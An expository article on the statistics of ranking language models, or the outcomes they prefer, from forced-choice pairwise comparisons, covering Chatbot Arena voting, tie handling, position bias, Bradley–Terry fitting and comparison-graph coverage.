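# Ranking many language models from forced-choice pairs: coverage, aggregation and reliability

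## What a preference matrix of language models records

A preference matrix is a table whose rows and columns list the same items. Each cell gives the share of comparisons in which a judge chose the row item over the column item. Researchers build these matrices around language models for two main purposes. One is to find out which of several dozen models gives the better answers, by asking people or another model to choose between two answers at a time. The other is to find out what the models themselves favor, by having each model choose between two outcomes, values or tasks. Both kinds of study usually end in a ranking, and they use much the same statistics to compute it from the choices.

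The method is about a century old. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how to place handwriting specimens, children's drawings or shades of gray on a scale, using only the proportion of times that observers put one above another. He then gave the law what he called a rather severe test in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a model for chess players in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same model independently in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). Bradley's later survey, *Paired Comparisons*, named food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the most notable fields of use. The method reached language models in April 2023, when Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors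 vote between the answers of two unnamed models, began to collect votes. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people on more than 50 models, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead had 23 models do the choosing and fitted a utility to each model's choices, which is a number for every outcome that expresses how strongly the model favors it.

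### Items, judges and cells

An *item* is whatever the study compares, which may be one model's answers, an outcome, a value or a task. A *judge* is the person or language model that chooses between two items. In a *forced choice*, the judge must answer "the first" or "the second", with no ties or abstentions. Thurstone already used this rule. Some of the studies below allow ties and count each one as half a win for each item.

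The count c(i, j) is the number of times a judge chose item i over item j. The two items were compared n(i, j) = c(i, j) + c(j, i) times, and the cell of the preference matrix holds the share p(i, j) = c(i, j) / n(i, j). If judges chose i in 60 of 100 comparisons with j, then p(i, j) is 0.6 and p(j, i) is 0.4. The two shares always add up to 1, so the cells on one side of the diagonal determine those on the other. The diagonal is blank because no item is compared with itself. A cell is also blank if its two items were never compared, because n(i, j) is then 0 and p(i, j) is undefined, whereas a draw is recorded as 0.5. Hamilton and colleagues don't assume that every pair has been compared, or that all pairs have been compared equally often.

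With several judges, the notation needs a third index. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) write n(i, j, k) for the number of times judge k compared i with j, so each judge has its own counts and shares. Adding up over k gives one pooled matrix, which no longer records which judge made which choice.

A win share can mislead when it is reported without its vote count. Chiang and colleagues print both for twelve of the models on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo's share against Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro's share against Mistral 7B Instruct are both 0.76, but the first is based on 3,053 votes and the second on 37. Four changed votes would move Gemini Pro's share by about eleven percentage points and GPT-4 Turbo's by about 0.1 points.

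The meaning of a share also depends on what varied between comparisons. Thurstone distinguished one observer judging the same pair many times from many observers judging it once each. A share of 0.6 from one observer means that the observer wavers, but the same share from a group may come from people who never waver, with six in ten firmly preferring the same option. Thurstone trusted his method with groups only "if the group is not split in some curious way".

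Studies of language models also vary the wording, the order of the options or the task. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two first names, two numbers or two invented city names. They presented each pair 100 times, using 50 wordings, each in both orders. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) varied the task. Each cell in their matrix averages over 750 prompts, with 500 difficult questions in areas such as software and mathematics and 250 requests for creative writing. A share of 0.6 could therefore mean a small advantage everywhere, or a large one in code and a deficit in stories.

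A model doesn't always like the item it chooses, because the meaning of a choice depends on the question. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven models four sets of 50 items each. One set came from the Moral Machine, an experiment about a runaway car that must hit one person or another. The models chose which person should be sacrificed, so the people at the top of the ranking are the ones the model protects least. In another set, the models had to pick the city with the larger population, so each cell records a belief that anyone can check against the census.

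The counts n(i, j) also define a *comparison graph*, which has a point for every item and a line between every two items that a judge has compared. Chawla and colleagues forced a choice on every possible pair, so each of their graphs has 50 points and all 1,225 possible lines. Blumer and colleagues shuffled their 200 names into a ring and compared each only with its two neighbors. Their graph has 200 of the 19,900 possible lines, although they made 20,000 comparisons. Several popular automatic benchmarks compare every model only with one fixed reference model, so the graph is a star centered on that model.

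### Models as items, as judges, or as both

On Chatbot Arena, the items are language models and the judges are people, but a language model can also be the judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected 22 models' answers to their 750 prompts and had a judge model compare the answers from all 231 pairs of models on each prompt, for a total of 173,250 comparisons. They did this with five judge models, which gave five separate 22-by-22 matrices and 866,250 comparisons in all. A ranking of the models depends on the judge or crowd and on the set of prompts, so the rankings from the five matrices may differ.

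When language models are the judges, each model produces its own matrix. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". Other studies compare values or pieces of work. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a protocol that asks a model which of two values is more important to uphold, and uses the answers to rank 16 values for that model. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues gave 20 models from ten providers the same 900 pairs of questions and 720 pairs of job tasks, and had each model start on whichever item it chose from each pair. "Preference" in this literature describes choices. Chawla and colleagues use the word in an as-if sense, and Wang and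 colleagues take no position on whether a model experiences anything.

Such a study ranks the outcomes separately for each model, so twenty models give twenty rankings. It does not rank the models themselves. One common way to compare the models is to measure how similar their rankings are. Wang and colleagues grouped the questions into ten types and computed the rank correlation between models, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The typical value was about 0.79. For job tasks, grouped by industry, it was only 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models showed no agreement. Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted utilities directly and found that more capable models resemble each other more.

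The other way is to reduce each matrix to a single number and sort the models by it. Both teams used the probability that three randomly drawn items form a cycle, in which the model chooses the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. This orders the models by how consistent their choices are. Saying that a model "came first" in a study of this kind makes sense only if the property used for sorting is named.

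In another group of studies, language models are both the judges and the judged. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) sent a scenario to two models and gave both replies to a third, together with a written list of principles on a theme such as kindness or deep ecology. The third model picked the reply that fitted the principles better, or declared a tie. It was not told which models had written the replies, and those models were not shown the principles. In the main experiment, eight models each served in all three roles, producing around 30,000 comparisons for each list. The ranking orders the models by how well the group as a whole judged them to fit the principles. It gives more weight to judges that the group rates highly, on the premise that a model that fits the principles better is also a better judge of them. Chang and colleagues consider this premise plausible for kindness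 but less so for plain speaking.

In that study, Chang and colleagues summarize the choices in a "trust matrix", which can be mistaken for a preference matrix because both have the models' names along both edges. The trust matrix has judges as rows and the models they judged as columns, so cell (i, j) measures how far judge i favors the replies of model j. In a preference matrix, cell (i, j) records how often i beat j, regardless of the judge.

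*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) describes a variant in which each model receives all the answers to a question at once, including its own, anonymous and shuffled, and ranks them from best to worst. A ranking of eight answers implies 28 pairwise choices. These choices cannot form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so a single judge's reply cannot show the inconsistency that separate questions about each pair might have revealed.

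### Why choices and not scores

A preference matrix records the results of comparisons between pairs of models. The more familiar benchmark table has a row for each model and a column for each question, and each cell records whether the model's answer matched the key. Each model is tested separately, so its score stays the same when another model is added to the table. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a release of 128,287 votes on 53 models, includes a warning about this difference. Visitors to the site write their own prompts, and the same prompt almost never comes up for two different pairs of models, so the votes can't be arranged into columns of shared questions.

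Benchmark scores need an answer key, and much of what people ask language models has none. Blumer and colleagues contrast asking when Netflix was founded with asking what to name a child. Chiang and colleagues argue that for open-ended requests like the second, a ground truth is hard to establish and sometimes unattainable. A judge can still read two replies and pick one. This method also works where an answer key exists, so the resulting ranking can be checked against the key. Chang and colleagues applied their version to GPQA, a test of hard science questions, and recovered the models' ranking without looking at the correct answers.

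Ratings, like forced choices, need no answer key. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes instructions for a judge model to either score a single reply from 1 to 10 or choose the better of two replies. Ratings require far fewer judgments. With 22 models, one prompt needs 22 ratings but 231 comparisons. However, every judge must use the scale in the same way, and one person may give a 7 to a reply that another would give a 5. Chatbot Arena uses choices because its makers saw no way to hold a large and changing crowd to one grading standard. Xu and colleagues report that model judges give more consistent verdicts when they compare answers directly than when they grade one at a time.

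The drawback is that a choice doesn't record how good either answer was. The better of two useless answers earns the same win as the better of two excellent ones, and if every model in the matrix improved by the same amount, their shares of wins might not change. Chatbot Arena has a "both are bad" button for pairs of useless answers, an option that a strict forced choice leaves out.

### Four models and three pairs

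Take four models, A, B, C and D, and a crowd of people who choose between two answers at a time. They preferred A to B by 60 votes to 40, B to C by 60 to 40, and C to D by 320 to 80. Nobody compared any other pair. (The same numbers could come from one model choosing between four outcomes.)

| Chosen (row) over (column) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.60 (60 of 100) | | |
| **B** | 0.40 (40 of 100) | – | 0.60 (60 of 100) | |
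| **C** | | 0.40 (40 of 100) | – | 0.80 (320 of 400) |
| **D** | | | 0.20 (80 of 400) | – |

Six of the twelve cells off the diagonal are empty. The comparison graph is a chain, here with the number of votes on each line:

```
A ---100--- B ---100--- C ---400--- D
```

Model C has the highest win rate, with 360 wins in 500 comparisons, or 72 percent. A won 60 percent of its comparisons, B 50 percent and D 20 percent. But 320 of C's wins came against D, which was not compared with A or B. C also lost most of its comparisons with B, and B lost most of its comparisons with A, so the win rates alone don't show which of the four is best.

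## How a forced choice is asked and what the answer means

In the matrix of A, B, C and D, 60 of 100 voters chose A over B. The count doesn't show whether some of them would have preferred to call a draw, or how many other votes the researchers discarded. What the count means depends on how the researchers asked the question and which replies they accepted. Two procedures are documented well enough to follow a single comparison from start to finish: Arena's, which collects votes from the public, and *Utility Engineering*'s, which questions the models.

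### One vote on Arena

Arena was previously called LMArena and, before that, Chatbot Arena. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that a visitor types a prompt and votes between two unnamed models' answers, and the site then shows both names. Before voting, the visitor can send follow-up prompts to the same two models. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Votes from the separate side-by-side mode, where visitors pick the models themselves, do not count.

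After a vote, the user can continue the conversation with a new pair of models, both of which receive the winning answer as context. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model instead receives the earlier answer from its own side of the screen. Later votes in a session therefore depend partly on what earlier models wrote. In the data that Arena released in July 2025, about 70 percent of votes were the first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes.

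Arena then filters the votes, as its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes. For the most frequent 0.5 percent of prompts, Arena keeps a limited number of votes and drops the rest, which removes about 10 percent of all votes. A language model flags conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering, for example by asking "What is your name?", and these make up less than 4 percent. Since September 2025 Arena has also removed votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. A new pipeline in January 2026 applied the filters more consistently and changed the rankings only slightly.

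Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before a model joins the leaderboard. Under the same policy, every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least 20 percent of battles are between two public models. Public models are typically equally likely to appear, but Arena reserves the right to adjust the odds for the sake of "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". The version of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave extra appearances for new and leading models as an example of an adjustment, but the current text omits that example. In the site's first year, Chiang and colleagues concentrated votes on pairs of models with similar performance because those were the hardest to separate.

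Unequal odds leave some cells of the matrix with far more votes than others. Arena compensates by weighting each battle in inverse proportion to how often battles like it appear. According to the policy, this keeps the scores unbiased whatever the odds. Weighting doesn't add votes to the sparse cells, though, and Arena's confidence intervals widened after it introduced an improved version of the weights in July 2025.

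Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10 percent of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it began to count the results. These conversations already have earlier turns, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder. Visitors can skip the vote, and Arena discards the skips, so every vote it keeps from this source is a choice of one answer or the other. According to the same entry, these voters favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier turns. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them when it computes the scores.

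### One pair in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues wrote two prompts for each pair of outcomes, the second with Option A and Option B swapped. In most experiments, they sent each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that lets the model's answers vary between runs. This gives 20 answers per pair, and the pair's cell in the matrix holds the share of answers in which the model chose the first outcome.

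The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about them all at that rate, so the procedure selects pairs in rounds. It starts with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and uses the answers to fit a provisional utility to each outcome. From the pairs not yet asked about, it then picks those whose provisional utilities are among the closest and whose outcomes are among the least compared so far. If too few pairs qualify, it loosens both conditions and fills any remaining places with random pairs. The researchers refit the utilities after each round of answers, before the next selection. Mazeika and colleagues report that this gives higher accuracy than random selection for the same number of questions.

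As a side effect, the rule directs most of the questions to pairs where the model has no clear preference, and the order of the options most often decides the answer on those pairs. An optional last step fills in some of the remaining pairs without asking the model. If the fitted utilities predict a winner with enough confidence, the step adds the prediction to the data as if the model had chosen that option.

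### Preference, indifference, incomparability and refusal

A chooser may relate to a pair of items x and y in several ways. *Strict preference*, written x ≻ y, means the chooser ranks x above y. *Indifference*, x ~ y, means the chooser ranks them equally. *Incomparability* means the chooser has no ranking of the two. Mazeika and colleagues call this a preferential gap and picture it as a missing line in the graph.

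A single answer can't distinguish indifference from incomparability, but making one option slightly better can. Someone who is exactly indifferent between two jobs will take the first if it comes with an extra $100. Someone who can't compare a career in music with one in law will usually still be unable to when $100 is added to one of them. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent only if they are transitive and *complete*. Completeness means that x ≻ y, y ≻ x or x ~ y holds for every pair, which rules out incomparability by definition.

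*Refusal* is a kind of reply, and it can occur with any of these relations. A model that refuses to choose between planning a nuclear meltdown and designing a lethal virus might still rank one below the other.

| State of the chooser | What a forced choice in both orders records |
|---|---|
| Strict preference | A share near 1 or 0, or closer to 0.5 if the chooser wavers |
| Indifference | A share near 0.5, from random answers or from one fixed letter |
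| Incomparability | Often the same 0.5, or a lean produced by the wording |
| Refusal | Nothing, if the researcher drops the reply; otherwise whichever option the format extracts |

An averaged share of 0.5 can therefore have several causes, and the share alone doesn't show which one produced it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) gives the example of a judge that always picks the first text. This judge scores 0.5 in every cell, so the habit can hide a preference that the judge would otherwise have shown.

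### Ties, opt-outs and discarded replies

One remedy is to let the judge declare a tie. Chatbot Arena offered "tie" and "both are bad" buttons from early on, which means someone has to decide how to score each. Suppose 100 people vote on models A and B, with 50 choosing A, 30 choosing B and 20 pressing "tie". Counting a tie as half a win for each model gives A a share of 0.60. Dropping the ties gives A 50 out of 80, or 0.625. If the 20 had pressed "both are bad" instead, the coding used by Stanford AIMS Lab, which scores that vote as 0, would give A 0.50. The same rule gives B 0.30, so the two shares no longer add up to 1.

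Counting a tie as half a win for each model is right if a tie means that the models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned this assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* and tested it on three sets of Arena votes, in which 30 to 40 percent of the battles were ties. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. When they stopped updating the ratings after ties, their predictions improved by a relative 1 to 3 percent, even though they still had to predict ties. Leaving out an equal number of random votes did not produce this gain. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the prompts that a language model had rated easiest, and 1.35 times as likely on those it had rated most objective. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on the chance of a tie. The gain in prediction is small, but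 the pattern suggests that many ties on Arena come from questions that almost any model can answer.

A neutral option can change the result far more when a language model is the judge. *Mind the Gap* let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when asked which of two values mattered more, and 48.2 to 100 percent of the answers were neutral, depending on the model. It ranked the values from the decisive answers alone and compared this ranking with one based on forced choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 once the model could be neutral about the values. When models could also be neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few decisive answers were left to support a ranking.

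A neutral option can also remove a finding. Mazeika and colleagues had inferred from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives in some countries well above lives in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compares a four-point scale, which forces a model to favor some lives, with a five-point scale that has a neutral midpoint. The four-point scale again produced a hierarchy of countries, but scores on the five-point scale were more uniform. This doesn't prove that the hierarchy was an artifact, because a model may have learned to give the neutral answer to sensitive questions whatever its other choices imply. But a forced-choice ranking can't show whether the model would have picked either option if it had been allowed to stay neutral.

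The order of the options can also affect whether a model chooses a neutral one. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a test on social bias in which "unknown" was one of three options and took each position in turn. The overall rate of abstention hardly changed with the order, but on 7.8 percent of the questions the model switched between answering and abstaining only because the options had moved.

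Another remedy is to keep the forced choice but add an item for opting out, such as "Do nothing". Fitted scores have no natural zero, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the researcher can set the score of "Do nothing" to 0. A positive score then means the model tends to choose that task over doing nothing, and a negative score means the reverse.

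One test compared two response formats on GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The twelve items were five tasks that an earlier Claude model had liked most, such as composing a short philosophical poem, five it had liked least, such as writing a guide to making a deadly opioid, and the options "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". In one format, the models replied in free text and a second language model identified which task they had picked, if any. In the other, structured output limited the reply to one of the two items offered. Every task's score had the same sign in both formats and for both models, so the format did not change which tasks the models preferred to doing nothing. However, the sizes of the scores differed substantially, in some cases by more than the confidence intervals allow.

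Refusals explain part of the difference. In free text, both models often declined to choose between two harmful tasks, which left few comparisons among those tasks and wide intervals for their scores. Structured output filled in the missing comparisons, but with choices the models might not have made otherwise. Free text also let the models reason before answering, and the test can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of refusals. The zero point also isn't entirely fixed. When each option was a sequence of two tasks, Haiku 4.5 rated doing nothing above some sequences whose tasks it had individually rated above doing nothing.

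The simplest remedy is to discard every reply that isn't a valid choice, but this can bias the results because there is evidence that invalid replies don't occur at random. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) reports that models opted out selectively, depending on cues in the prompt. Only three of the models gave enough valid replies in all four of the repeated studies, and four of the five reasoning models fell short in at least two. The remaining choices then represent only the questions that a model answered. Researchers who discard invalid replies should therefore report how many there were for each pair, so that readers can distinguish 10 valid replies out of 20 from 10 out of 10.

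### Does always answering "A" express indifference?

Swapping the options exposes a kind of answer that a single order would hide. For some pairs a model gives the same letter both times, which means that it picks one outcome in the first order and the other in the second. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how language models express indifference when the format leaves no other way. Their argument has five steps:

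1. Same-letter answers are confined to pairs on which the model has no confident choice, and they become rarer as models get larger.
2. Within one model the letter tends to be the same across all such pairs. GPT-4o leaned toward "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet toward "B".
3. A chooser who is indifferent and must still name a letter can either pick at random or settle on one letter as a placeholder.
4. If the fixed letter is a placeholder, the correct entry in the matrix is 0.5, which is what averaging over the two orders produces. Utilities fitted to the averaged data should then predict the model's other choices better than utilities fitted without averaging.
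5. They do, across a wide range of models, on comparisons held out from the fitting.

An example with GPT-4o supports the third step. Offered $10,000 or a car, the model chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both orders. Its point of indifference should therefore lie between those sums, and at $3,000 it answered "A" in both orders. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds the same pattern more broadly, with position bias concentrated on choices between options of nearly equal utility.

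The held-out accuracy is good evidence that giving the same letter in both orders doesn't reveal a preference for whichever outcome came first, but it is weaker evidence that the model is indifferent. Averaging removes the letter's influence whatever its cause, so the fit should also improve if the model had stopped attending to the outcomes. High overall accuracy doesn't settle which explanation is right. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the elicitation with seven newer models and predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, which shows that most choices follow the outcomes but doesn't explain the rest.

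Another interpretation is that a model that picks the same letter in both orders does so only out of habit, so its answer reveals nothing about the pair. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) compare such a model to a student who marks the first option on every question without reading. An examiner who swaps the options on half the papers will record exactly 50 percent and mistake it for balanced judgment. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values, 20 times in each order, and counted a dilemma as locked if the most frequent letter was the same in both orders. A model that answered at random would be locked on about 34 percent of dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 11 of the 18 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 18. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on nine, too few to rule out chance.

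They then changed the interface and allowed the models to reason. Opus 4.8 was locked on 61 percent of dilemmas through Anthropic's subscription command-line tool, 39 percent through its API, and 22 percent once it was allowed to reason. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 100 to 22 percent when it could reason. The choices also moved away from an even split. On an index from 0 (an even split on every dilemma) to 1 (complete consistency), Opus 4.8 rose from 0.34 to 0.66 with the change of interface alone, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 0.06 to 0.63 with reasoning.

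This is hard to reconcile with settled indifference, which shouldn't depend on the software used to ask the question. A defender of Mazeika and colleagues could answer that reasoning creates a preference where there was none, and Won and colleagues themselves don't treat choices made with reasoning as the model's true values. The two teams also studied different models and questions. Always choosing the same letter may well reflect indifference when the options are a car and $3,000, and a failure to engage when the question is a moral dilemma.

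An experiment could start from existing data to test whether a model that picks the same letter in both orders is indifferent between the outcomes or has a habit of picking that letter. Mazeika and colleagues compared averaging over the two orders with not averaging, but comparing same-letter pairs entered as 0.5 with the same pairs left out would be more informative. If the letter expresses indifference, the two outcomes have nearly equal utilities, and entering the pairs as 0.5 should improve predictions of the model's choices between each of these outcomes and others. If the letter is a habit unrelated to the outcomes, leaving the pairs out should predict those choices at least as well.

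New questions could then test small improvements. GPT-4o's sums of $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000 are too far apart, since a habit of answering "A" whenever a choice is difficult would produce the same three results. Suppose the model prefers $3,100 to $3,000 in both orders. If it was indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should now choose $3,100 over the car. If it still answers "A" in both orders at $3,100, $3,500 and $4,000, a single point of indifference can't explain those answers, and incomparability or habit becomes more likely.

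The same pairs should also be asked with a third option, "no preference", placed first, second and last in turn. An indifferent model has a reason to choose it, while a model with a habit should keep choosing the same letter or position. Studies disagree about which of the two such a model follows. *GYROval* (2026) reviews them and treats the letter as the stronger influence, so the experiment should also print option B above option A in half of the questions. Mazeika and colleagues replaced the letters with other labels, such as "Red" and "Blue", and found that the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same. But those utilities come from data averaged over both orders, so we can't tell from them whether the habit changed.

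## Coverage: how many pairs and how many repeats

Asking about each pair in both orders, or adding a third option, multiplies the number of questions, so few researchers can ask about every pair as often as they would like. They have to choose a *coverage*, meaning which pairs the judge compares and how many times each. Coverage determines whether the answers yield a ranking, how precise the ranking is, and how likely it is to change as more answers come in. A matrix can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, the votes on A, B, C and D rank all four models and leave little doubt that C ranks above D, but A's lead over B is barely distinguishable from chance.

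Researchers need a model that relates results from different pairs to rank items that nobody compared directly. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item i a *latent score* s(i) and sets the probability of choosing i over j to 1 / (1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j))). Two items with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an item that leads by 1 has a 73 percent chance of winning. If i wins a share p of its comparisons with j, the formula gives a score difference of ln(p / (1 − p)). Leaderboards often print scores on the Elo scale, where one unit of latent score is about 174 points.

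### Ford's condition

In 1957 L. R. Ford Jr. proved that a set of results gives every item a unique finite score if and only if, however the items are split into two groups, each group has won at least once against the other. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, restates this condition as a graph. If every win is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, a path of arrows must lead from each item to every other. The matrix of A, B, C and D meets the condition because each model on the chain has both beaten and lost to each of its neighbors.

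A matrix can fail in two ways, and the first is that it splits into groups with no comparisons between them. If nobody had compared B with C, for example, the votes would still order A against B and C against D, but they would not connect the two pairs. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) states that no amount of data within the groups can then rank an item in one against an item in the other.

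The graph can also be connected and still fail. Suppose that C had won all 400 comparisons with D:

| Wins of row over column | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60 | | |
| **B** | 40 | – | 60 | |
| **C** | | 40 | – | 400 |
| **D** | | | **0** | – |

Now D has never beaten anyone. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. If D trails C by 5, the probability of 400 straight wins for C is 7 percent. At a gap of 7 it is 69 percent, and at 10 it is 98 percent. A larger gap always fits better, so no value is best. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that some fitted probabilities are then exactly 1, which here means D could never win.

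*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) points out that the Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic function with a normal distribution, has no finite estimates in these cases either. The paper proposes altering the win counts so that a solution always exists. The votes support placing D last, but the size of the gap then depends on how much the researcher adds to the counts. Adding half a win to each side of the C–D comparison gives C a lead of 1,161 Elo points, while adding a tenth of a win gives it a lead of 1,441.

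Sometimes even the order is doubtful. Suppose a single voter had compared B with C and chosen B. Together, A and B would then have won every comparison with C and D, and the fit would put an infinite gap between the two groups based on one vote.

A perfectly consistent judge also violates the condition. If a language model's choices always follow one order from best to worst, the ranking is clear, but the top item never loses, so no finite scores exist. The same problem arises with human voters when items differ greatly in strength. An item with a 1 percent chance of beating its only opponent has a 37 percent chance of winning none of 100 comparisons.

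### The precision of a score difference

Once the scores exist, their precision depends first on the number of votes. For two items compared directly, the variance of the score difference follows in three steps:

1. With n independent votes, the observed share has a variance of p(1 − p) / n.
2. The score difference is ln(p / (1 − p)). Its slope, the amount by which it changes per unit of p, is 1 / (p(1 − p)).
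3. A small error in the share is multiplied by this slope, so the variance is multiplied by the slope squared. The result is 1 / (n p(1 − p)).

*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) uses the same expansion and shows that the part it leaves out shrinks faster than the main term as n grows. The formula divides by zero when every vote goes the same way.

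For A and B, the variance is 1 / (100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 0.042. For C and D, it is 1 / (400 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 0.016. Nobody compared A with C, but their score difference is the sum of the differences A–B and B–C. The votes on those two pairs are independent, so the variance of the A–C difference is the sum of the variances for A–B and B–C.

| Pair | Score difference | Variance | Standard error | Elo difference (standard error) |
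|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.41 | 0.042 | 0.20 | 70 (35) |
| B–C | 0.41 | 0.042 | 0.20 | 70 (35) |
| C–D | 1.39 | 0.016 | 0.13 | 241 (22) |
| A–C | 0.81 | 0.083 | 0.29 | 141 (50) |
| B–D | 1.79 | 0.057 | 0.24 | 311 (42) |
| A–D | 2.20 | 0.099 | 0.31 | 382 (55) |

So A ranks first and C third by score, although C had the highest win rate and A the second-highest. The fit predicts that A would beat C in 69 percent of comparisons. The data provide no check on this prediction, because a chain has only one route from A to C.

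These standard errors assume that votes are independent. One Arena visitor cast 118 votes in a single session, so the effective number of votes there may be smaller than the number cast.

### The shape of the comparison graph

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, describe precision using an electrical network in which each compared pair is a resistor with resistance 1 / (n p(1 − p)). With enough comparisons, the variance of the difference between any two items' scores is close to the network's resistance between them. Resistances in series add, just as variances add along a chain of comparisons. Parallel routes lower the resistance because the inverses of their resistances add.

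This shows where more votes would help. The standard error of the difference between A and D is 0.31. Doubling the votes on C and D, already the most-compared pair, from 400 to 800 would only reduce it to 0.30, because most of the uncertainty comes from the other links in the chain. But 100 votes between A and C, if they came out as predicted, would reduce it to 0.21. They would also test the prediction of 69 percent by comparing A and C directly.

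The effect of the graph's shape grows with the number of items. Suppose that 50 equally good models share 12,250 comparisons:

| Design | Pairs compared | Votes per pair | Standard error in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 1,225 | 10 | 22 |
| Ten random opponents for each model | 250 | 49 | about 23 on average |
| Star: one reference model against all others | 49 | 250 | 31 between two other models |
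| Ring: two neighbors for each model | 50 | 245 | 79 between opposite models |
| Chain | 49 | 250 | 154 between the two ends |

Comparing a fifth of the pairs loses almost no accuracy if the opponents are chosen at random. Han and colleagues prove a general version of this for designs that compare each pair at most once. On a well-connected graph, the resistance between two items depends mostly on how many comparisons include each item, and hardly on which opponents it is compared with. On a ring or a chain, errors accumulate with the distance between items.

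Hendrickx and colleagues compared graph shapes using a fixed number of votes for each compared pair. Their bound on the relative error of the estimated strengths grows with the square root of the number of items for a chain, a ring and a "barbell" (two fully compared groups joined by a chain). For a star, a grid and a random graph, the bound stays constant apart from logarithmic factors. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) had already derived bounds that depend on the graph's shape, to guide the choice of pairs under both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models.

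Blumer and colleagues arranged 200 names in a ring and made 100 comparisons per neighboring pair. This design can show whether a model prefers one name to its neighbor, but it is poorly suited to ranking all 200. Fitting scores to these comparisons would give a standard error of at least 1.4, or about 245 Elo points, for the difference between names on opposite sides of the ring.

If a random design selects each pair with the same probability, the comparison graph usually splits into disconnected parts once that probability drops below about ln(N) / N, where N is the number of items. For 50 items this threshold is 8 percent, or roughly four opponents per item. Han and colleagues prove that all the scores become accurate together as the number of items grows, if even the least likely pair has a probability somewhat above this threshold. Above that minimum, the probabilities can vary freely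 between pairs. Their theorem describes a limit and doesn't give an exact number for 50 models, and they add a balancing condition for the usual normal-based confidence intervals.

All of this assumes that score differences predict choices. Suppose the better model wins 60 percent of the time, however large the gap. In a star, every model better than the reference would then beat it 60 percent of the time, and no number of votes could separate them. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) proves that a connected graph is enough under models such as Bradley–Terry, but that many connected graphs are not enough under weaker assumptions. The difficult cases include graphs with a large group of items that were never compared with each other, such as the outer points of a star. A sparse design therefore relies on an assumption in place of the missing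 comparisons, and may not provide the data to test it.

### How many votes a given gap requires

The number of votes also depends on how small a gap the researcher wants to detect. An Elo gap of g points corresponds to a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400)), which is 0.571 for 50 points and 0.514 for 10 points. Write δ for the margin above one half. A test at the 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if the number of direct comparisons is about

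n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²) ≈ 1.96 / δ².

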